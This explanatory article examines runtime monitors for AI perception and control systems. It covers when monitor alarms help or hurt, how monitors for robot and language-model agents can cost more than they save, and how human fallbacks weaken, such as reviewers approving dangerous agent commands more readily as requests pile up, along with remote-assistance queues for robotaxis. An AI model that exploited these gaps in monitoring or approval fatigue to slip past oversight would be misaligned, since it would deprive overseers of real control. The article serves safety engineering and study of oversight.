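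With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of the images. The input monitor rejected every image and so caught every error. The model monitor caught only about 6 percent of the errors. One likely reason is that it examines the runways the detector has found, so it has nothing to examine when the detector finds none. Dario and colleagues conclude that the input monitor should run first and remove badly damaged images, and the model monitor should then check the rest.

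The input monitor also misjudged both kinds of blur. With one kind, at medium strength, it rejected every image, although the detector was still right on 58 percent of them. With the other kind, frosted blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39 percent, yet the monitor rejected only 19 percent of the images, the same share as when they were undamaged. Four simple image properties evidently weren't enough to reveal frosted blur. A more elaborate input monitor might do better, and Dario and colleagues deliberately chose a simple one to illustrate the principle.

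They accept a high rejection rate for damaged images because such damage is rare. That is reasonable for a faulty camera on one aircraft, but fog affects every aircraft approaching the same airport, so all of them would need their fallback at the same time.

### Pedestrians in a driving simulator

Yang and Wang (2025) report far better results in *Taming Silent Failures* from a monitor that checks a detector's output over time. Their rule for a pedestrian detector in simulated driving requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90 percent of the images while an object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead of the car. A program translated this rule into a monitor, which used less than 0.1 percent as much processor time as the detector.

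One test of a monitor for a pedestrian detector covered 100 normal scenarios with clear visibility and 100 degraded ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the degraded runs without giving any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in the normal runs. In one failure it caught, glare from low sun affected the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor flagged the failure because a pedestrian it had been tracking vanished without leaving the area.

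The large difference from the runway results comes partly from what counted as an error. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output broke the safety requirement, and the monitor checks much the same requirement, so this definition partly explains the high detection rate. In one failure the monitor caught, the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images while a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, though the detector never completely lost the pedestrian. The runway monitors had to find wrong answers using signals that are only loosely related to whether an answer is right.

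The monitor missed two failures in which the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the rule and propose another rule, that the detector must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. But a car on the road can't apply that rule as written, because another sensor or detector would first have to identify the object as a pedestrian.

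The number of runs also limits the conclusions. If the monitor raised a false alarm in a fraction *p* of normal runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent that chance is 37 percent, so seeing none would not be surprising. For a rate of 3.6 percent it is about 2.5 percent, which is why Yang and Wang give 3.6 percent as the upper end of their 95 percent confidence interval. Showing by the same method that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 runs without a false alarm. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, and the same kind of interval for its detection rate is 79 to 99 percent.

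A hundred runs can therefore show that a monitor doesn't raise false alarms constantly in the conditions tested and that it catches most failures of the kinds the testers created, but not that false alarms are rare enough for a fleet that makes thousands of trips a day. Nor can they show how the monitor handles situations missing from the simulator. Yang and Wang also don't report how many false alarms occurred in the 69 degraded runs without a failure. Those runs matter most for availability, because rain and glare can make a detector's confidence fluctuate even when it is right.

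### When errors are rare

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 images and is wrong on 1 percent of them. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct results. The monitor then raises 90 true alarms from the 100 errors and 495 false alarms from the 9,900 correct results. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, point to a real error.

In the terms used above, the safety gain is 0.009, the residual hazard 0.001 and the availability cost 0.0495. At ten images per second, 10,000 images take less than 17 minutes, and the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. False alarms tend to come in bursts, since an odd shadow that triggers one will probably trigger another in the next image. How much they matter depends on how the car responds. Slowing slightly does little harm, but braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash.

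If *p* is the error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *w* the share of correct results wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

*cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

At an error rate of 20 percent, like the runway detector's, 82 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be right. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, less than 2 percent would be right. Improving the detector therefore makes each alarm less likely to be right unless the monitor improves too. For half the alarms to be right at an error rate of 1 percent, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 percent of correct results.

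Monitors for newer driving systems face the same problem. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what it intends to do, and produces a path for the car. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested monitors that use a second AI model to check whether the path matches the explanation. The best monitor used Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker and had information about the road's lanes. It flagged 7 of 9 unsafe plans and 18 of 91 safe ones, so only 28 percent of its alarms were correct. If 1 percent of plans were unsafe, rather than the test's 9 percent, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 10,000 plans would produce about 78 true alarms and 1,960 false ones.

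The other two unsafe plans matched their explanations, so even a perfect check of this kind would have missed them. The test was also easier than real driving in one respect, because a car would have to filter out bad explanations itself. In the test, the researchers did this beforehand by hand, removing 50 of the 150 explanations because they misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or made no sense.

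A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for two flagged plans in a row before raising an alarm. When Yu and colleagues tried this with a smaller checker, the share of alarms that correctly identified a mismatch rose from 58 to 88 percent, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88 to 60 percent. Waiting for the second plan adds only a tenth of a second here, because the driving model produces ten plans per second. The checkers can take much longer. One large model needed a median of 3.75 seconds per plan, enough time for the driving model to produce 37 more. The fastest checker took about a tenth of a second, but it raised 38 false alarms on the 91 safe plans.

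## When acting on an alarm does more good than harm

The benefit of a correct alarm and the harm of a false one both depend on how the system responds. If a robot stops whenever its monitor warns of a dropped object, stopping doesn't help if the object is already falling, and a false alarm ruins an attempt that would have succeeded. Most tests of monitors measure how well they predict failures, but not whether the system's response prevents them.

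### The recoverability horizon

The *recoverability horizon* is the last moment at which an available response can still succeed. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured one on a physical robot arm that carried a box on a flat tray at full speed. They replayed a movement in which the box had fallen and triggered the emergency stop partway through. If the box still fell, they stopped earlier in the next replay, and if it stayed on, they stopped later, halving the interval each time until they found the latest stop that saved the box. When they scored their monitor, they counted any alarm after that moment as false because it came too late to use. On the real robot, about 94 percent of the alarms from the best version of their monitor were both correct and in time.

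A response other than an emergency stop might still work later, or might not work at all. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how the horizon changes with the response. They tested two learned controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The controllers made 1,562 attempts at various tasks and failed 262 times. The simulator saved its complete state every 8 or 10 steps, so the researchers could return to a saved state, try a response and see how the attempt ended. They did this 128,340 times.

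Let *Q*(*t*, *a*) be the probability that response *a*, begun at step *t*, completes the task in the remaining time. The horizon is the latest *t* at which some available response has *Q*(*t*, *a*) of at least 0.5. The researchers ran at least four branches for each response at each saved state, and 16 where the result was close. They used a deliberately low estimate of *Q* so that a few lucky runs wouldn't make a state look recoverable.

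The study compared two responses. The robot either continued or followed a fixed script in which it froze, in some cases lowered and opened its gripper, backed away, and then returned control to the learned controller. The table shows how many failed attempts had at least one recoverable point under each response.

| Controller and condition | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
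|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, disturbed tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, disturbed tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, some added noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more added noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first condition, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable point if the robot could either continue or run the script, compared with 14 if it could only continue. The other 32 had no recoverable point with either response. In the 13 failures where either response could work, the script moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps, in attempts that lasted at most 220 steps.

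In the two conditions with added noise, the script made matters worse. One likely reason is that it takes 20 to 30 steps and moves the arm away from a position where the controller might have recovered by itself. With π0.5, the script rescued as many attempts as continuing did, but its median horizon was step 70 instead of step 90.

A horizon can also pass well before anything looks wrong. For OpenVLA-OFT on the disturbed tasks, the median horizon for continuing was step 44. When the robot later dropped the object, it did so a median of 34 steps after the horizon. An alarm triggered by a visible drop would miss the period in which the attempt was still likely to succeed.

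There is not always a single point after which stopping is too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues re-examined 20 failures with more branches and found that in eight of them the script's chance of success rose and fell during the attempt. The halving search of Shangguan and colleagues assumes that once a stop is too late, every later stop is too. That is plausible for a box sliding off a tray, but less so for an arm that can try a grasp again.

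### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even when a response would work, it may do more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues analyzed this for the simplest response, which is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. They measured every loss in resets and assumed that the time a typical successful attempt takes is equivalent to 0.1 resets.

A correct alarm saves little under this response, because the failing attempt would have needed a reset anyway. It saves only the steps between the alarm, at step *t*_d, and the time limit, at step *T*_f, when the attempt would otherwise have ended. If each step costs *c*, the saving is *c*(*T*_f − *t*_d).

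A false alarm causes a much larger loss. The robot performs a reset it didn't need, which adds 1 to the loss, and then has to complete the task from the start, which adds *C* on average. It saves only the time it would have spent finishing the interrupted attempt. If the false alarm comes at step *t*_fa and the attempt would have succeeded at step *T*_s, the total loss is 1 + *C* − *c*(*T*_s − *t*_fa).

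Now let *p* be the share of attempts that fail, *d* the share of those failures in which the monitor raises an alarm, and *f* the share of successful attempts in which it raises a false one. The average saving per attempt is *pdc*(*T*_f − *t*_d), and the average loss is (1 − *p*)*f* times the cost of one false alarm. The two are equal at the break-even rate

*f*\* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *dc*(*T*_f − *t*_d) / [1 + *C* − *c*(*T*_s − *t*_fa)].

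Below this rate, acting on the alarms costs less than never intervening. At this rate, a task costs the same with or without the monitor, so *C* can be the cost without the monitor.

The next table gives the paper's values for a simple monitor that measures how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre. The researchers set its threshold to produce false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts.

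| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail, *p* | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures with an alarm, *d* | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Mean step of those alarms, *t*_d | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Length of a failed attempt, *T*_f | 220 | 220 |
| Mean step of a false alarm, *t*_fa | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Natural length of falsely stopped attempts, *T*_s | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Cost per step, *c* | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
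| Cost of a completed task without the monitor, *C* | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
| **Break-even false-alarm rate, *f*\*** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
| **Actual false-alarm rate, *f*** | **7.25%** | **7.04%** |

In 1,000 attempts, OpenVLA-OFT fails about 137 times and succeeds about 863 times. The monitor catches 121 of the failures and saves 87 steps on each, equivalent to 0.09 resets, or 10.8 resets in total. Each false alarm adds work equivalent to 1.24 resets, so the monitor breaks even at 8.7 false alarms, or 1.01 percent of the 863 successes. It raises about 63, which add the equivalent of 78 resets. The net loss is 67 resets per 1,000 attempts, or 0.0835 per completed task, which increases the work per completed task by 28 percent.

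A better detector could improve on this only to a limited extent. If it recognised every failure at the first step, it would save all 220 steps, equivalent to 0.23 resets, but one false alarm would cancel the savings from five or six correct ones. Since there are about six successes for every failure, acting on its alarms would do more good than harm only if false alarms occurred in less than about 3 percent of successful attempts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put this limit at 2.8 to 3.3 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4 percent for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted attempts would have lasted.

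### Accurate monitors that cost more than they saved

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested five kinds of monitor on up to four sets of attempts each, 15 combinations in all. On five of the usual measures of how well or how early a monitor detects failures, 61 of the 75 results favoured the monitor. But when they compared the cost of acting on the alarms with the cost of never intervening, none of the 15 combinations showed a saving. A decoy monitor with access to the true outcomes showed a saving every time, so the cost test was possible to pass.

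The detection scores were high partly because every failure in the experiment was a timeout. Failed attempts therefore lasted 220 steps and successful ones were shorter, so counting steps alone separated the two perfectly. The hand-movement monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole attempts but only 0.637 over the early part.

Using the same alarms to trigger the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor showed a clear saving on the disturbed tasks. Choosing each threshold to minimise cost resulted in no alarms at all on new attempts in five of eight cases.

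The exceptions occurred where failures were frequent. A monitor that reads the controller's internal activity did better than never intervening in three of six tests on the noisier versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Its largest saving was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34 percent of attempts failed. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is about three times as large there as in the worked example, so if nothing else changes, the monitor can raise about three times as many false alarms before acting on its alarms does more harm than good.

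Gentler responses to alarms can also do better. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot a monitor that predicts what the cameras should show after each movement and raises an alarm when the images differ too much from the prediction. The robot then replans the rest of its current movement without a reset. It completed 27.6 percent of its tasks when it replanned on a fixed schedule, and 31.5 percent when it replanned about as often but in response to alarms. Improving the replanning and adding a memory of earlier steps raised this to 36.1 percent.

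Shangguan and colleagues made their robot arm slow down as the estimated risk rose, so a false alarm delays it by a fraction of a second. In one demonstration, a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds failed at 0.86 seconds without the monitor. With the monitor, it succeeded in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8.

The results from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues are therefore strong evidence about two particular responses, but they don't establish a general limit on monitors. The researchers ran all the experiments in simulation, on variations of only ten basic tasks. They also chose the penalties themselves. The main example showed a loss when they valued a successful attempt's time at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, but no setting included damage to the robot, the object or a person.

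### When a missed failure can kill

When failures cause physical harm, stopping a failing attempt can save far more than the remaining steps. Let *H* be the average harm, measured in resets, from an uninterrupted failure, and let *k* be the share of correct alarms that come early enough to prevent that harm. A correct alarm then saves, on average, *c*(*T*_f − *t*_d) + *kH*. The cost of completing a task, *C*, also rises by *pH*/(1 − *p*), because a new attempt can fail and cause harm.

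With the figures for OpenVLA-OFT and alarms that always come in time, the break-even rate changes as follows:

- With no harm, it is 1.01 percent.
- With harm worth one reset, it is about 11 percent.
- With harm worth 100 resets, it is about 82 percent.

The monitor with a 7.25 percent false-alarm rate would therefore have been worth using if each failure also caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets. When *H* is very large, the break-even rate approaches *kd*, the share of failures in which the alarm prevents the harm. Acting on the alarms then does more good than harm as long as this share is larger than the share of good attempts that the monitor interrupts.

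In this case, whether the monitor is justified depends heavily on how early its alarms come. If only one alarm in ten came early enough to prevent harm, each failure would have to be as harmful as about 32 resets for the same monitor to break even. If fewer than about one in twelve did, the monitor would not be justified however harmful the failures were, because the share of failures in which its alarms prevented harm would be smaller than the share of successes they interrupted.

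The calculation also assumes that a needless stop is harmless. If it isn't, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway or Auto GCAS pulls up a jet unnecessarily, that harm should be counted as part of the harm of a false alarm. For rare fatal failures, nobody can estimate *p*, *H* and *k* precisely from a few thousand trips, but the formula can still show which of them the decision depends on.

### Interrupting language-model agents

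Interrupting a software agent built on a language model can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Jain and Vedam (2026) give a calculated example in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would fail, and a monitor correctly flags 45 of those but wrongly flags 5 of the runs that would succeed, which makes it 90 percent accurate. The system restarts every flagged run. If a new run succeeds 80 percent of the time, the restarts gain 36 successes and lose 1. If a new run can never succeed, restarts triggered by the same monitor gain none and lose 5.

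In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of monitoring a coding agent depended largely on what the agent did after an alarm. The agent fixed 66.6 percent of software problems without a monitor and 66.8 percent when it restarted from scratch after each alarm. With the same alarms, it fixed 71.8 percent when the new run could also inspect and reuse the code changes from the interrupted one.

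In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a monitor interrupts an agent but leaves the same agent in charge. Their monitor was a small language model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. After an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

They ran each task with and without the monitor and counted the changes in outcome. Let *p* again be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor, *r* the share of those failures that the interruptions turn into successes, and *s* the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate changes by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*s*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *s*/(*r* + *s*).

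In one run of 100 questions, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly without interruptions. Interruptions corrected 7 of the 42 failures but caused 11 of the 58 successes to fail, a net loss of 4 correct answers. At these rates, interruptions would help only if the agent failed on more than 53 percent of questions without them. Another agent, based on MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64 to 38 percent correct when interrupted. It often responded to an interruption with actions that set off further alarms, until it ran out of steps. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3 to 46 percent.

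The clearest gain came on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. In a pilot with 50 tasks, the agent had failed on 89 percent of them, above the estimated break-even point of 82 percent, so a gain was expected. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on interruptions. At this failure rate, though, one pass over 50 tasks would yield only five or six successes, so estimating how many successes the interruptions spoil takes repeated runs.

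The paper's success rates are firmer evidence than its counts of rescued and spoiled tasks. For an agent based on GLM-4.7, an appendix lists 58 rescues and only 13 spoiled successes on two benchmarks, which is inconsistent with the main results, where those benchmarks show no gain.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that better failure prediction would help little, since even interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 percentage points on the question-answering test. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, agree that predicting failure is not enough, because two runs may both be very likely to fail when a stronger model could rescue only one of them. They show that it can help a great deal to predict the *intervention value*, the expected result of intervening, which the system can compare with the expected results of continuing and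 of giving up.

To measure it, they replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and tried all three options from there. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over to an expert program was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent. No threshold on the risk score could separate the two groups well, because they were mixed together along the whole range. Calibrating the score to match actual failure rates didn't help either, because it doesn't change the order of the cases.

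Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on the same 26 features, changing only what it predicted. Its *regret*, the average shortfall from the best option in hindsight, was 0.51 when it predicted failure and 0.09 when it predicted the value of intervening.

The advantage held in a test on 300 new tasks where a stronger model, GPT-5.4, could take over. The system that acted on predicted failure handed over 48 percent of the tasks and completed 37 percent, while a system trained on the results of all three options handed over 35 percent and completed 45 percent. The original agents completed 24 percent without intervention.

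These gains are much larger than those of Vasudev and colleagues on the same benchmark, probably mainly because the response to an alarm is different. After a warning or a second try, the weak agent is still doing the task, while GPT-5.4 has abilities that the agent lacks. Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker response, which was to ask the same model to check its own answer. With that response, the benefit of the better predictor was small on one reasoning benchmark and not clearly above zero on another.

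The online test also shows how much the value of quitting depends on the penalty for failure. A success earned 1 point, a failure lost 1 point and quitting scored 0, with small deductions for each step and each handover. The best system completed 45 percent of the tasks, but because it failed on 27 percent, it averaged only 0.02 points per task. Quitting every task after one step would have averaged −0.01. If the penalty for failure were ten times as large, quitting every task would have been clearly better than using this system, which was trained with the smaller penalty.

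Measuring intervention value requires trying several responses from the same starting point. That is practical in a simulator or a replayable software environment, where Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly doubled data collection time. A robotaxi company can't replay a real street, so it would depend on a simulation of how other drivers and pedestrians react. The helper in Zhang and colleagues' work, GPT-5.4, was available whenever the agent needed it, but a company can't assume that a human helper would be.

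## People as the fallback, and what happens when too many requests arrive

A human helper can be unavailable because they aren't paying attention when the machine fails or because they are busy with another machine. Inattention is the main danger with a test driver who sits in one car all evening, while a robotaxi company with a few dozen staff and thousands of cars has to worry more about requests waiting in a queue.

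### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor fallbacks for systems that usually work. She wrote about process plants and aircraft whose automation had no learned components. She argued that designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. People are left mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

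Both jobs get harder as the automation gets better. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Taking over requires up-to-date knowledge of what the system has been doing and skills that fade without practice, and an operator who has only been watching may lack both. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, whose operators rarely step in, may need the most spending on training.

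*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to resume control of a car. The mean times in those studies averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster when a sound or vibration warned them. When the average time was longer, times also tended to vary more between drivers, so a design that allows only the average time gives many drivers too little. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 54 metres in 2.7 seconds and 400 metres in 20.

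Drivers in such experiments usually get a warning, but the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had to notice the danger herself. On the evening of 18 March 2018 the car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

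The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking her, but did not classify her as a risk. Bus & Motorcoach News' *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that video from inside the car showed the operator looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. At about 40 miles per hour, a car covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to react would travel 48 metres before braking and, slowing at 7 metres per second squared, another 23 before stopping. At night the operator might have seen the pedestrian later than the sensors did, but an alarm at the moment of detection could well have left her enough time to stop.

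Uber had turned off emergency braking while the computer was driving. According to KQED's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber did this to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour and relied on "an attentive operator" to step in. Needless hard braking is dangerous, so the concern was legitimate. But the decision left the operator's attention as the only protection if the detector misjudged a pedestrian. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

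### Approving what an agent wants to do

People also act as a fallback for software agents, which can ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Someone who rejected 3 percent at random would approve 97 percent and let through nearly all the dangerous ones. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users read some requests closely, although people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

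A better test is to insert a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

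The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose company database was at stake. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Low stakes can't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Some of the decline could come from differences between people, because those who passed 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The most natural reading is still that people answer less carefully with each additional request. A company that asks people too often can therefore lose the protection of careful review long before anyone has to wait for an answer.

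### Offered load and the Erlang C formula

Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from cars rather than monitoring them continuously, so their capacity is limited by how many requests they can answer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include a team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions, so fewer are available for routine questions.

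Whether 70 agents are enough depends on the *offered load*, the number of requests per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one takes. It equals the average number of agents who would be busy if no request had to wait. If 50 requests arrive per minute and each takes one minute, the offered load is 50.

The load has to stay below the number of agents, or the queue keeps growing. Even below that limit some requests have to wait, because they arrive unevenly. Call centres estimate how many with the Erlang C formula. For *N* agents and an offered load *A*, the probability that a request must wait is

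*P* = *W* / (*S* + *W*),

where *W* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*) and *S* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!.

*S* is the sum of the relative likelihoods of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *N* − 1 requests in progress, which are the cases where at least one agent is free. *W* is the same sum for the cases where every agent is busy. If a request takes *s* minutes on average, the average wait over all requests is *Ps*/(*N* − *A*). The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that every request waits until an agent is free.

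The next table applies it to 70 agents. The one-minute handling time and the request rates are assumptions, since Waymo hasn't published either.

| Requests per minute | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | under 0.1 seconds |
| 60 | 15% | 0.9 seconds |
| 65 | 44% | 5 seconds |
| 69 | 86% | 52 seconds |

At 50 requests a minute, a car almost always gets an agent immediately. The load can rise by 30 percent before the average wait reaches five seconds, so a company may see little sign of trouble until the load is close to the limit.

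At 100 requests a minute the formula no longer applies. The agents answer 70 a minute, so the queue grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour 900 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 900/70, or about 13 minutes. If the rate then falls back to 50 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 45 minutes to clear.

In a real fleet, though, a car that is already waiting doesn't need to send a second request, so new requests would arrive more slowly as more cars got stuck, unless the waiting cars repeated theirs. The queue would stop growing, but only because much of the fleet was standing still.

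### How many cars one person can help

The handling time in this calculation depends heavily on what the agent has to do for the car. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested this with 23 people with no experience of remote operation. Simulated cars approached road works that they couldn't or weren't allowed to get through alone. Between one and four requests arrived at once, and the participant had two minutes to guide all the cars through.

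Each participant tried three methods: drawing a path with the mouse, clicking a series of points for the car to connect, and choosing from paths that the car suggested. When more requests arrived at once, participants missed more of them and cars waited longer for attention. Participants' workload ratings, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four.

The method of guiding the cars made about as much difference as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.1 when people chose a suggested path and 9.7 when they drew one, and with four requests, participants who had to draw missed far more of them than those who chose. The same staff can therefore handle more requests if the cars suggest sensible paths, but when none of the suggestions is right, the agent needs a slower method.

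Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three requests at a time may be appropriate. They narrow this to two partly because they say satisfaction was highest there, but their results show higher satisfaction with one request, since lower scores are better on their scale. The participants were also young and rested, worked without network delays, and did each combination of method and number of requests only once, so an agent late in a long shift could probably handle fewer.

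The software let participants with four cars control one and watch a second while the others waited. Giving an agent several requests at once moves part of the queue from the company's list to the agent's screen, where the waiting requests distract the agent. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) assign each remote operator one vehicle at a time. A separate fleet manager decides which request comes next, because understanding one car's surroundings takes too much attention to combine with overseeing a fleet.

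### What seven companies would not disclose

Nobody outside the companies can calculate the offered load, because it also depends on how often the cars send requests for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for this rate in February 2026, and all seven refused to give it. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so the 50 requests a minute in the example would mean one request every eight miles. The true rate could be far lower, in which case 70 agents would have plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day.

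The senator's report focuses more on network delay. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator objects that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold, because no federal standard exists.

How much the delay matters depends on the agent's authority. Someone who drives a car remotely at 10 miles per hour, as Tesla's staff can, sees it about 1.3 metres behind its true position when the images take 300 milliseconds to arrive. At motorway speed the gap would be close to ten metres. Colley and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast car within seconds. When a stopped car is waiting for permission to cross, a delay of a tenth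 of a second is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes.

The companies replied that their cars would ignore dangerous or outdated advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, and Waymo argued that network quality matters more than distance. But a Waymo car passed a school bus because an agent gave it wrong information, so the software doesn't reject every bad answer.

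The report also criticises Waymo for employing half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's licence instead of a US one. Waymo says it checks every agent's driving record and background. The senator asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote assistance and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The most useful rule for judging whether a fleet has enough help would require companies to report how often their cars request it and how long they wait.

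### When one event makes every car ask

Even published averages could hide an overload. Suppose a fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute, but one event raises this to 100 a minute for half an hour. The average over the day is about 12 a minute, which would keep 12 of the 70 agents busy. But more than one in six of the day's requests arrive during that half hour, when the queue grows to 900.

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which isn't true when cars running the same software meet the same blackout. Adding more cars to the fleet smooths out unrelated requests, but it makes the surge from a shared event larger.

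Goodall (2024) describes an extreme case in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. If driverless cars did all the driving in the United States, and each needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are moving in Boston alone at any moment. If an emergency stopped them all, there would be nearly eight vehicles for every operator in the country, including those off shift.

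The figure of 397 hours is based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged from automated driving in California in 2018, not on how often cars ask for remote help today. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because the cars would have to need help about eight times as often before ordinary demand justified a national workforce as large as Boston's traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut

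San Francisco had a smaller version of this problem on Saturday, 20 December 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. According to Smart Cities Dive, PG&E said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later. 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals early in the outage, and over the whole day they crossed more than 7,000 of them. At about 3 pm Waymo began to return cars to its depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, several hours into the outage, the number of confirmation requests began to climb well above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections in streets that were already congested. At about 5:55 pm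 Waymo suspended its ride service and worked faster to park the cars or call them back.

The company hasn't explained in detail why the surge came at 5 pm, after the outage had peaked. Its director of product for driving behaviour, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing that the cars met more and more dark intersections as the blackout continued into the evening. The sun sets just before five in San Francisco in late December, so nightfall may also have made the software less certain, though that is a guess.

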